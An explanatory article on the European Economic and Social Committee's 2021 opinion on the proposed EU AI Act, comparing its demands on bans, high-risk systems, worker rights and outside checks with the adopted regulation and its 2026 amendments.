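# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2021 Opinion on the Proposed EU AI Act

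## The Committee, the proposal and how the opinion was made

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, or the Committee) is the advisory body through which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups comment on European Union law before lawmakers adopt it. On 22 September 2021, the Committee adopted an opinion on the AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Commission had proposed five months earlier. It welcomed the proposal but asked for a stricter law, with wider bans, certain decisions reserved for people, outside checks on every high-risk system, a complaints procedure and a say for workers and civil society. The opinion was not binding. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the co-legislators that amend and adopt the Commission's proposals, passed the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

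### The Committee

The 1957 Rome Treaties set up the Committee to involve economic and social interest groups in building the common market. According to the European Parliament's *The European Economic and Social Committee* (2024), national governments nominate its 329 members and the Council appoints them for renewable five-year terms. The members sit in three groups, each with about a third of the seats: Employers (Group I), Workers (Group II) and Diversity Europe (Group III), which represents other interests such as farmers, retailers, the liberal professions and consumers. Members may not take instructions and must act in the general interest of the EU.

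Article 13(4) of the Treaty on European Union makes the Committee an adviser to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Articles 300 to 304 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (TFEU) set out the details. Lawmakers must consult the Committee before deciding in certain fields, including the alignment of national laws for the single market under Article 114 TFEU. The Commission based the AI Act mainly on that article. The proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives its purpose as improving the internal market through one legal framework for AI, so that goods and services using AI can cross borders freely. Because the Commission chose Article 114, the consultation was compulsory, and the EESC (2021) filed its opinion as "Mandatory".

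The treaties require the institutions to ask for the Committee's opinion but not to follow it. The institutions can set a deadline of a month or more, after which they may go ahead without an opinion. The Committee cannot vote on the law or veto it. The preamble to the AI Act, as published by the Council of the European Union (2024), includes the phrase "Having regard to the opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee". This standard formula shows that the lawmakers completed the consultation step, but does not indicate whether they agreed with the opinion. The same formula appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also under Article 114. A footnote in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) dates the Committee's opinion on that amendment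 to 18 March 2026.

An opinion can therefore have influence only through persuasion, and the Committee has some regular opportunities to persuade. Under a cooperation agreement of February 2014, the European Parliament reserves a seat for an EESC member in relevant committee meetings. It has also agreed to invite the Committee's rapporteurs, the members who draft its texts and steer them to a vote, to present substantial opinions at hearings. But each opinion competes with many others for attention, since the Committee produces about 170 opinions and other advisory documents a year, some 15 per cent of them on its own initiative.

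### The proposal it was asked about

The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. It treated AI systems as products that must meet requirements before sale, much as EU law treats machinery or medical devices, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Commentators usually draw this scheme as a pyramid with four levels of risk.

At the highest level of risk, Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices. The first was the use of subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm, and the second was the exploitation of vulnerable people with the same result. The third was social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that leads to harmful treatment. The fourth was police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces,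 such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database on the spot. The Commission attached exceptions to this last ban.

The draft allowed high-risk systems, the level below the banned practices, on certain conditions. A system could fall into this level if it was a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex II, or a safety component of one. It could also do so if its intended use appeared in Annex III, which covered remote biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. The Commission could later add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not need the full lawmaking procedure.

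The conditions covered risk management, the quality of training and test data, documentation and logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Most of the obligations fell on providers, the companies or bodies that develop a system and place it on the market. A provider had to build the system to the requirements, put it through a conformity assessment, keep a quality management system, monitor the product's performance after sale and register stand-alone systems in an EU database. For most Annex III uses, the provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies would check remote biometric identification and AI inside products that already needed an outside check.

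"Users" in the proposal were the organisations that used an AI system, such as an employer or a police force (the adopted AI Act calls them "deployers"). They had far fewer duties than providers, chiefly to apply the oversight measures the provider specified. The European Commission later described these duties as limited to what was necessary for the system to operate safely throughout its lifetime.

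On the third level, Article 52 imposed transparency duties. People had to be told, for instance, that a system was trying to read their emotions or sort them into categories by their bodily features. All other systems were minimal risk and carried no new obligations, though providers could adopt voluntary codes of conduct. The Committee used its own term, "medium-risk" AI, apparently for the systems with transparency duties.

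The draft treated a job applicant rejected by a screening program only as someone to protect. The applicant was neither a provider nor a user, and had no complaint procedure of their own. The Committee made several of its demands because of this gap.

### From referral to vote

The Committee's Bureau, the members who direct its work, took its decision on the file on 23 March 2021, four weeks before the Commission published the draft. The EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German text of the opinion, dates the Parliament's formal referral to 7 June and the Council's to 15 June. The second date marks the end of a silence procedure. In the Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2021), dated 10 June, the Council's secretariat invited comments until noon on 15 June and said it would treat the decision to consult as taken if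 none came.

The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group. She had sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI and advised the Council of Europe, according to *EESC approves Catelijne Muller's Opinion on the EU AI Act*. The expert group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and the Committee judged the proposal against them, listing five requirements that it thought the Commission had not specifically addressed. The Commission also drew on the group's work, calling its draft "deeply rooted" in it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much of that work could become law.

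The Committee's section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption, one of six specialised sections, adopted the draft opinion on 2 September. The 563rd plenary session, held by videoconference, adopted it on 22 September with 225 votes in favour, 3 against and 6 abstentions, a total of 234 votes in a Committee of 329 seats. The tally does not show how each group voted, but because only nine members voted against or abstained, few of the employers who took part can have opposed the opinion, even though it asked for heavier duties on companies. Large majorities are common in the Committee, however, and no one voted against its other opinions on AI from these years.

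The opinion appeared in issue C 517 of the Official Journal on 22 December 2021, as number 2021/C 517/09. The EESC's *Parere del Comitato economico e sociale europeo sulla proposta di regolamento* (2021), the Italian version, confirms the number, the dates and the vote. The Committee's own file reference is INT/940.

### A second opinion on the same day

Item 08 in the same issue, the EESC's *AI – coordinated plan* (2021), is also about AI and is easily confused with the opinion on the AI Act. It is file INT/939, by Marie-Françoise Gondard-Argenti, a French member of the Employers' Group. The plenary adopted it on the same day by 235 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. It covers the Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of investment and joint action by the Commission and the member states, and mostly discusses funding, data, skills and support for small firms. The Commission requested it under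 Article 304 TFEU.

The confusion began with the Committee's press release, *AI in Europe*, which covers both opinions in one text. It calls for a complaints and redress mechanism, then adds that Europeans should have the right to challenge decisions taken solely by an algorithm. The mechanism is in the AI Act opinion (INT/940), but the right to challenge appears only in the other opinion, at point 1.6 of INT/939. A speaker for the Committee later listed that right among the AI Act opinion's recommendations in a speech at the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholder Summit*.

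The two demands would cover different cases. The redress mechanism, as INT/940 describes it, is for organisations and citizens who have suffered harm from an AI system. The right to challenge an automated decision is for anyone who has received one, whether or not they can prove harm, but it does not apply where a person made the final decision with a machine's advice.

### Where the opinion came from

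By 2021 the Committee had been working on AI for several years, with Muller as rapporteur on the main files. In 2017 it issued an own-initiative opinion, which no institution had requested, on the consequences of AI for society. The EESC (2017) published it in the Official Journal on 31 August. The opinion named eleven areas for action, which Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* summarises as ranging from ethics, privacy and employment to warfare and superintelligence. It also introduced the principle of "human-in-command", which the Committee has defended ever since. Eurasia Review's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Muller's definition that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". In her view, people should also decide if, when and how AI enters daily life, and which tasks to hand over to it.

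Three years later, in February 2020, the Commission set out its first plans for regulation in a White Paper. The EESC's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the plenary adopted on 15 July by 207 votes to none with 6 abstentions, called its tone "slightly 'fatalistic'", as if AI were bound to arrive and lawmakers could only regulate its use. The opinion also strengthened the human-in-command principle, which now meant that Europe should always keep the option of refusing a given type of AI altogether.

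The Committee's opinion on the White Paper already contained other arguments it made in 2021. It doubted that a conformity assessment, whether done once before sale or repeated, could guarantee trustworthy AI, because a system includes the organisation and the people around the software, and these keep changing. The White Paper defined high risk as requiring both a risky sector and a risky use, and the Committee warned that this would miss dangerous uses in supposedly safe sectors, such as targeted advertising during elections. It also wanted biometric recognition allowed only in controlled environments, under strict conditions and where its effect was scientifically proven. The Commission dropped the two-part test in its 2021 proposal and listed particular uses in Annex III, but it kept assessment before sale at the centre of the scheme.

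In its 2021 opinion, the Committee welcomed the proposal's emphasis on health, safety and fundamental rights, and its coverage of systems built outside the EU but used inside it. It also accepted the logic of the pyramid, since not every use of AI carries a risk and not every risk needs the same remedy. Its doubts concerned the middle of the pyramid, where it warned that meeting the requirements "does not necessarily mitigate the risks of harm", least of all to rights that debates on AI seldom mention, such as the presumption of innocence or the right to strike. A recruitment or policing system might have good data, full documentation and a trained supervisor and still do something that nobody should use a machine to do. The Committee also objected to what it saw as the draft's premise that a system that meets the requirements may largely take over decisions from people, even in law enforcement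 and the courts.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission answers the Committee's opinions in batches. Its reply to this one is item 19 of a follow-up report on the September 2021 plenary. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, and Commissioner Thierry Breton were responsible for the reply, which lists in two columns the points of the opinion "considered essential", in English, and the Commission's position on each.

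The report is undated. Item 19 cites the proposed directive on platform work, which the Commission put forward on 9 December 2021. Item 20, which concerns a different opinion, mentions a declaration on digital rights that the Commission proposed on 26 January 2022. Elsewhere, the report refers to the second quarter of 2022 as still to come. The full report therefore dates from early 2022, probably February or March, although officials may have drafted item 19 some weeks earlier.

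The Commission's reply is fuller than one might expect, given the Committee's advisory status. It runs to some eighteen pages and gives reasons for nearly every refusal. However, its left-hand column leaves out several paragraphs of the opinion, so some of the Committee's criticisms get no direct answer. These include its warning that putting contested uses on a high-risk list may make them look legitimate (point 4.13) and its criticism of AI in education, including software that watches students during online exams (point 4.16). The Commission was also defending its own draft and could not speak for the Parliament or the Council, which could still change the draft.

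## What the opinion wanted covered and banned

The Committee agreed with the Commission that the four practices in Article 5 of the proposal had no social benefit and should be illegal. But it wrote that some of the wording was unclear, which could make the bans hard to interpret and easy to get around. It wanted to widen nearly all of the bans.

### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf. The ban applied when a score rated people's trustworthiness over a period of time and led to unfavourable treatment that was either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to what they had done. A city that scored residents and cut their housing benefit because of parking fines would probably have broken this rule, but a private landlord who turned tenants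 away for the same reason would not.

The Committee asked lawmakers to extend the ban on social scoring to private organisations and semi-public bodies. It saw "no place in the EU" for rating how trustworthy citizens are, whoever does the rating. If the law allowed private scoring, the practice could spread to areas such as the workplace. The Committee also wanted a clearer line between social scoring and acceptable evaluation, and suggested drawing it where the information used is no longer relevant or reasonably related to the evaluation's goal.

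In its press release, the EESC called this an "all-out ban" and gave decisions on loans and mortgages as an example of what it wanted to rule out. Its position in the opinion is milder, because it accepts evaluation for a proper purpose. In point 4.19, it treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, which the law would allow under conditions, and asks lawmakers to add other systems that decide who may use essential private services to the high-risk category. That request would make little sense if the Committee had wanted to ban credit scoring altogether.

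FinTech Futures' *Regulate or ban* (2021) set the Committee's view beside that of the European Banking Federation. The federation also treated credit scoring as a high-risk use, but wanted the rules to cover only systems that evaluate access to credit, not AI used elsewhere in the credit process. It also feared that national authorities would apply the rules unevenly, so that some banks would face stricter requirements than competitors in other countries. The federation and the Committee therefore disagreed less about the ban than about the high-risk list, which the Committee wanted to lengthen.

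The European Commission defended the narrower ban by citing public authorities' power over people and the scale of their scoring systems, which often affect the entire population. It thought the draft's conditions already separated legitimate evaluation from unacceptable scoring. The argument from power is the stronger one, since people cannot choose another tax office but can usually try another bank. The argument from scale is weaker because a credit agency that supplies most of a country's lenders can also score most of its adults, and someone with a bad score will have the same score at the next bank.

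The co-legislators sided with the Committee on this point after others, including the European Parliament's culture committee (2022) in a draft, proposed the change. The adopted Article 5(1)(c) does not mention public authorities, and the Act's Recital 31 refers to scoring "by public or private actors". The article also drops the word "trustworthiness", so the ban can apply to scores that rate something else. *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that the ban also covers the scoring of groups, such as workers or consumers.

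But the lawmakers kept the conditions almost word for word. Scoring people is still legal unless it leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban also covers only scoring that takes place "over a certain period of time", which generally excludes a one-off rating.

Article 5 does not include the Committee's test. The Committee would have considered whether the information is relevant to the purpose, whereas Article 5 depends on where the information came from and whether the treatment is fair. These tests can give different results. For example, a fraud conviction comes from outside banking but is plainly relevant to a bank. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) bring the two tests closer together by interpreting the condition on unrelated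 contexts as covering data with no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the article authoritatively.

The Committee would have called it acceptable evaluation for a lender to use an AI system to score applicants on their income and debts, because this information bears on whether they can repay. The AI Act also allows this. According to the Commission, such credit scoring falls outside the ban as long as the lender follows consumer protection law, though the system still counts as high-risk.

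The lender might also use applicants' social media activity, saying that their posts help to predict default. A machine-learning system can find some statistical link between repayment and almost anything, so if such a link is enough to make information relevant, the Committee's line excludes very little. The phrase "reasonably related" suggests that the Committee also wanted an understandable reason for the link, but it did not elaborate.

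The AI Act's ban probably applies, because the posts come from a social context unrelated to lending and refusing a loan is unfavourable treatment. The European Commission's examples of illegal scoring include a private credit agency that decides on housing loans using unrelated personal characteristics. The law on consumer credit is clearer, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to obtain information from social networks when they assess creditworthiness.

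Friends' defaults are a harder case because a friend's missed payments are lending data, so the condition on unrelated contexts may not cover them (although the lender may have learned of the friendship from an unrelated source, such as a phone's contact list). The better argument is that the applicant has done nothing wrong, so their own behaviour cannot justify a refusal or a higher interest rate. The Committee would presumably have objected too, since point 4.20 criticises police systems that direct suspicion at people partly because of how their friends and relatives behave.

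In the guidelines, the Commission no longer relied on the distinction it had drawn in its reply. It wrote that private scoring can have "similarly harmful consequences" to public scoring, and gave examples of prohibited and permitted scoring. A life insurer may not set premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank. A motor insurer may charge a driver more for speeding recorded by a device in the car, if the increase is proportionate. An online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

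A company cannot avoid the ban by buying scores from someone else. If the authorities investigate, the company must show that its data relate to the purpose and that the treatment is justified. Employee evaluations for a specific lawful purpose remain legal, so the AI Act only partly meets the Committee's concern about scoring at work.

### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the proposal banned subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously notice, only where they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Committee objected that these techniques can do other damage, such as changing how people vote. It added that AI is often used to choose whom to target, while the technique itself may involve no AI.

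The Committee's redraft dropped the word "subliminal" and would have banned any AI system "deployed, aimed at or used to" materially distort a person's behaviour, if this was likely to harm anyone's fundamental rights, or democracy and the rule of law. The Committee wanted a similar change to the ban on exploiting vulnerable people in Article 5(1)(b).

The European Commission replied that its draft already covered systems that only select whom to target, if they do so covertly in order to distort those people's behaviour. It refused to extend the ban to other kinds of harm, arguing that the ban had to stay narrow so that companies would know what was illegal. It said other laws could deal with the remaining risks, such as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading and aggressive selling.

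The Commission's argument about certainty was reasonable, because a company can test whether its product makes people ill but would struggle to predict whether a regulator would see harm to democracy. However, the directive protects consumers, not voters, who were the Committee's own example.

The adopted ban lies between the two positions. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, and any kind of harm, provided it is "significant". It also applies where a system distorts behaviour without anyone intending it, which appears to go further than the Committee's wording. The European Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which may cause some to have a heart attack. Lawmakers also added people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation to Article 5(1)(b),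 which the Committee had not requested.

They did not add harm to democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a political campaign uses an AI system to deceive a hundred thousand voters, each of whom changes their vote but suffers no other loss. The Committee's text would have covered this. In its guidelines, the Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Wider harm to society may add to these, but the Commission requires a significant effect on individuals in every case. On that reading, the campaign might escape the ban. The article does not list types of harm, though, so a court could take a broader view.

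### Biometric and emotion recognition

Biometric recognition is the automated reading of faces, gait, voice or other bodily features to identify people or infer something about them. The proposal banned only live identification by police in public places, so police could still identify people from recorded footage, and the ban did not apply to anyone else. For most emotion recognition, the proposal required only that the people subjected to it be told.

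The EESC warned that this would allow constant emotional assessment in workplaces, shops, stadiums and theatres. It called for four bans, which would apply in private premises as well as in the public spaces that the EU's data protection authorities had emphasised.

| Ban requested in the opinion | Exceptions in the opinion | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces, gait, voice and other biometric features in publicly or privately accessible spaces | Authentication in specific circumstances, such as entry to security-sensitive areas | Bans real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |
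| Recognising behavioural signals in the same spaces | None in point 4.8, but some health uses in point 1.7 | No general ban |
| Sorting people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | None | Bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for labelling datasets and for law enforcement (Article 5(1)(g)) |
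| Inferring emotions, behaviour, intent or traits | Very specific cases, such as some health uses | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)) |

The European Commission answered that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already prohibited, in principle, biometric identification outside law enforcement. Member states had passed laws on police use of identification from recordings but none specifically on live identification, so the proposal filled a gap. The Commission also considered live identification more dangerous because it can make a large part of the population feel watched, deter people from demonstrating, and leave little time to correct a mistake. For other remote identification, the Commission relied on the outside checks in its draft.

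The Commission defended emotion recognition because it might help blind people or people with autism. It also defended systems that sort people by their bodily features, which might be used to check the age of video gamers. The Committee's health exception mentioned patients' emotions, so it might not have covered a blind person's device, which would read the emotions of other people. The Committee's ban on sorting people, read literally, would have made the age checks illegal, because age is one of the grounds in Article 21 of the Charter. But a few good uses could equally have justified a ban with more exceptions. The Commission also did not answer the Committee's objection that emotion recognition has no sound scientific basis.

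The co-legislators took that objection seriously, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems in recital 44 of the AI Act. Yet they banned them only at work and in education, where employers and schools have power over the people concerned. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. Similarly, a supermarket may not use cameras to see whether its staff are happy, but with safeguards it may use them to pick out customers who seem about to commit a robbery. The scientific doubts apply to reading customers' emotions as much as employees', so they would support a wider ban than the one the lawmakers passed.

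Emotion recognition outside work and education became high-risk, which is stricter than the proposal. The rules cover only inferences from biometric data, so they exclude software that judges someone's mood from written text. The medical exception is also narrow and does not allow an employer to use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression among staff.

The lawmakers changed the ban on live identification by police least. Police may still use live identification to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and other specific threats, and to locate suspects in listed offences, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material and left the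 earlier bans unchanged.

### The definition of AI and systems already in use

The proposal defined AI as software that uses techniques listed in Annex I, such as machine learning, and generates outputs for objectives set by people. The EESC reported that the list was disputed by AI scientists, who said that some entries were not AI and that important techniques were missing. It recommended deleting Annex I and defining AI as software that generates such outputs "in an automated manner". The Commission wanted to keep the list for legal certainty and said it could update it by delegated act. The EESC's definition would not have needed updating, but it was so broad that it could cover a payroll spreadsheet, which also produces outputs automatically for a human purpose.

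The adopted Article 3(1) has no list of techniques, and Annex I of the AI Act now lists product laws. But lawmakers did not use the Committee's definition either. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must operate with some autonomy and infer from its input how to generate outputs, which excludes much ordinary software. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, so people need not have set them. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

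The Committee also wanted the law to cover "legacy" systems, meaning those already in use when it took effect. The proposal exempted high-risk legacy systems unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. The Committee feared that organisations would rush systems into use to avoid the requirements. The European Commission replied that applying the rules retroactively would be disproportionate and, in many cases, technically impossible. It added that the bans and transparency duties would apply to older systems too, which met part of the Committee's concern.

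Article 111(2) of the AI Act keeps the exemption for high-risk systems, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In 2026 the European Union extended the period that worried the Committee by postponing the requirements for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The cut-off for the exemption moved with them. A private employer could therefore put a recruitment system into service in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design did not change significantly.

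The Committee had more success with the EU's large databases for visas, asylum and border control, listed in Annex IX of the proposal. The draft exempted AI components in service there before a set date, unless they later changed significantly. The Commission called this a limited exception that would let the databases start working on time. Article 111(1) as adopted requires components that enter service before 2 August 2027 to comply by 31 December 2030, whether or not they change. The 2026 amendments kept that deadline.

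## What the opinion wanted for high-risk systems, workers and people harmed

The EESC understood the draft to allow a dangerous use of AI as a high-risk system only if the use benefited society and a set of requirements reduced its dangers. The Committee thought some of the uses in Annex III did not meet these conditions.

Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change most of the articles relevant to the Committee's demands.

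### The case against the list

In point 4.13, the EESC was concerned that listing contested AI uses with doubtful or no benefits in Annex III could make them look legitimate, normal and ready for mass use. It also said that meeting the requirements does not always remove the harm. If it was right on both points, a vendor could comply fully and still sell a harmful system with an official label.

Putting a use of AI on the high-risk list does not legally approve it. The European Commission noted in its reply that the draft left intact other laws on whether particular uses are lawful. A data protection authority can therefore still stop a system that meets every requirement. But high-risk systems carry the CE marking, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU requirements, and a school or employer buying such a system could take the marking as approval of the use itself.

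Software that watches students during online exams is a good test of this argument. The EESC called it highly invasive and said it lacked a sufficient scientific basis. The proposal's list did not name it, but lawmakers later added it. Its makers will have to test and document it, which is better than having no duties. But the software also now has the official status the Committee feared. The Committee's argument therefore supports banning a harmful use more than it supports leaving it off the list.

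The Committee asked lawmakers to add telecoms and internet infrastructure to the list of high-risk systems, and regretted that the draft did not mention elections. The adopted Annex III partly covers both, through "critical digital infrastructure" and systems intended to influence an election or how people vote.

For infrastructure, however, the list still covers only safety components. The Committee had wanted the law to cover more than these, in both infrastructure and products, and gave the example of an AI thermostat that regulates a boiler. In 2026 the European Union instead narrowed the definition of a safety component, excluding AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A thermostat that only saves energy is therefore not a safety component, but one that could dangerously overheat the boiler may be.

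Lawmakers moved one contested use from the high-risk list to the bans. The Committee had objected to police systems that assess whether someone is likely to offend, because they base suspicion on traits the person shares with convicted criminals. The European Commission replied that it had listed these systems as high-risk because it recognised the danger. Article 5(1)(d) of the adopted Act bans such predictions if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that starts from facts linked to a crime, and individual risk assessments in migration and border control remain on the high-risk list.

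For the remaining uses, the EESC wanted a rule for cases where meeting the requirements clearly would not reduce the harm enough. It suggested amending Article 16(g) of the draft, which obliged providers to take corrective action only if a system did not meet the requirements. The European Commission replied that data protection, equality and consumer law would still apply, and that its draft would make breaches easier to trace.

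The Commission could have given a better reply by citing Article 67 of its draft, which already let authorities act against a compliant system that still endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act keeps this power in Article 82. But authorities will normally use it after a system is on sale, and only if they learn of the problem, whereas the Committee wanted providers to deal with the problem before the system goes on sale.

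### The five missing requirements

The Committee also wanted to add five requirements for high-risk systems from the 2019 ethics guidelines: human agency; privacy; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; explainability; and environmental and social wellbeing.

The European Commission said it had covered most of them. Human oversight would protect human agency, good training data would reduce discrimination, and transparency duties would help users interpret a system's output. Other laws already protected privacy and equality. The Commission admitted it had left out environmental and social wellbeing, which it found "practically difficult" to assess and turn into enforceable duties. It proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead, which could also cover accessibility for people with disabilities and the diversity of development teams.

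This answer is fair on social wellbeing, since it is hard to say what an inspector would measure in a recruitment program. It is less convincing on the environment, because energy use is measurable and the AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document it. In Article 16(l), lawmakers also made accessibility requirements binding for high-risk systems.

The Commission's answer on explainability was incomplete, because the draft required systems to be understandable to the organisations using them, such as a bank, but did not require an explanation for the bank's customers. Article 86 of the adopted Act, discussed below, partly fills this gap.

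### Decisions for people alone

In line with its human-in-command principle, the EESC wanted the law to reserve certain decisions for people, not just set better requirements for the machines making them. It named the courts, law enforcement, social services, healthcare, housing, financial services, labour relations and education as areas where decisions can have a moral side and serious consequences.

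Human oversight is a weaker safeguard because a high-risk system may still decide first, and its decision stands unless someone intervenes. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

A program that drafts judgments could satisfy Article 14 if a judge can change the drafts, even if the judge signs nearly all of them unchanged. The Committee objected that judging is much more than finding patterns in past data. The European Commission agreed that a judge must make the final decision, but said such limits normally come from the laws of each sector. Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals help to interpret a law and create no duties.

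The Commission's answer works well for judges, because procedural law already gives them the power to decide, but less well for dismissals. EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by a machine, but it has exceptions, and an employer may avoid the restriction by having a manager review the result. The Court of Justice made the restriction harder to avoid in the 2023 SCHUFA case by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

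The Platform Work Directive of October 2024 goes further by requiring that a person make any decision to suspend or end the contract or account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a food courier. Sectoral law can therefore reserve decisions for people, as the Commission said, but EU law has no equivalent rule for a warehouse worker with an ordinary contract.

The Committee did not say how far a person could rely on a machine before the decision stopped being their own. A manager who dismisses everyone on a computer-generated list has formally made each decision. To prevent this, a law would also need to require that the person deciding has enough time and information to review each case properly.

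### Workers

The EESC was especially concerned about AI that monitors, tracks and evaluates workers. It feared that adding these systems to the high-risk list would cause conflicts with national labour laws and collective agreements. An EU regulation takes precedence over conflicting national law, so a vendor might argue that no country could restrict a system that met the EU's requirements. The Committee wanted a guarantee that employers would fully inform and involve workers and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) in deciding whether to use AI at work, and in its development, purchase and deployment.

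The European Commission replied that the proposal was mainly a single market law and did not determine "how and whether" anyone could use AI at work. For problems specific to platform work, it pointed to the directive it had just proposed.

Lawmakers dealt with the possible conflict through Article 2(11), which lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce laws, and allow collective agreements, that are "more favourable to workers". A country can therefore give works councils a veto over monitoring software, for example. The provision appears unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

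The Committee got much less on worker involvement. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It gives workers no say in the decision, and an employer could comply by informing them after buying the system. Workers have a right to consultation only where other EU or national laws provide it.

The Committee also wanted employers to train the workers who would oversee high-risk systems, and to protect them from demotion or dismissal if they disregarded a system's output. The European Commission agreed about training but said that job protection belonged in labour law. Article 26(2) now requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, however, the European Union weakened the broader duty on staff training in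 Article 4. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must "support the development" of that knowledge.

The AI Act does not protect overseers from punishment. If a recruiter often overrides a program's ranking of applicants, the employer may treat this as poor performance. Applicants could also suffer, because a recruiter who fears for their job will probably accept more of the program's mistakes. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal and other penalties, but only in platform work.

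The Committee has continued to press for stronger workers' rights, but its members have been less united than in 2021. Its later opinion *Pro-worker AI* called for laws to fill the gaps in workers' protection and keep people in control. Members adopted it by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, and the EESC reported that its Employers' Group had tabled a counter-opinion. The employers supported the human-in-command principle but thought existing law was sufficient.

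In March 2026 the Committee adopted an opinion on AI and working conditions at the request of the Cypriot presidency of the Council. According to the EESC's summary of its key points, *Enhancing quality in employment and working conditions*, the Committee wanted the Commission to review existing law and then propose EU legislation specifically on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and evaluate workers. It also saw an opportunity to extend the directive's principles on algorithmic management to all workers, which would address both the dismissal of ordinary employees and the protection of overseers.

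The European Parliament asked for legislation on algorithmic management in December 2025. It wanted humans to make the final decisions on ending contracts and changing pay, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The Commission responded on 10 March 2026 but was vague about its intentions, as Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported.

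### Outside checks and the postponement

The EESC feared that providers assessing their own systems would reduce complex requirements to a checklist of yes-or-no answers, and wanted an independent body to assess every high-risk system.

The European Commission refused to make checks compulsory for everyone because the bodies that would do them were still building capacity, and because such a requirement might be disproportionate or even counterproductive at such an early stage. It preferred documented self-assessment, a public database of systems and strong enforcement after sale.

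In its answer on support for small firms, the Commission estimated developers' compliance costs at EUR 6,000 to 7,000, or 4 to 5 per cent of the average cost of an AI system. This excluded outside checks, which most developers would not need. The explanatory memorandum to the proposal put verification at another EUR 3,000 to 7,500 for a system costing about EUR 170,000. An outside check could double a small firm's compliance bill, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the system's cost. On these figures, cost alone was a weak reason to refuse to require outside checks.

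The argument about capacity has held up better. When the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, it cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems. It also let bodies that already check products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products for 18 months before they must apply for designation under the AI Act. If thousands of recruitment and credit systems had also needed outside checks, the queue for assessment would have been longer. Lawmakers could still have phased in the checks as capacity grew.

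The adopted Article 43 largely follows the Commission's approach. Providers assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics. That category now covers emotion recognition and sorting people by bodily features as well as remote identification. Providers of biometric systems may also assess themselves if they fully apply the official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside checks to other uses by delegated act. Under the 2026 amendment, adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside check.

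An independent assessor has less reason than the developer to overlook faults, so the Committee's proposal would probably have made the assessments more honest. It would have done less to prevent harm from how an employer or a police force uses a system, because the assessor mainly examines the product and its documentation before sale.

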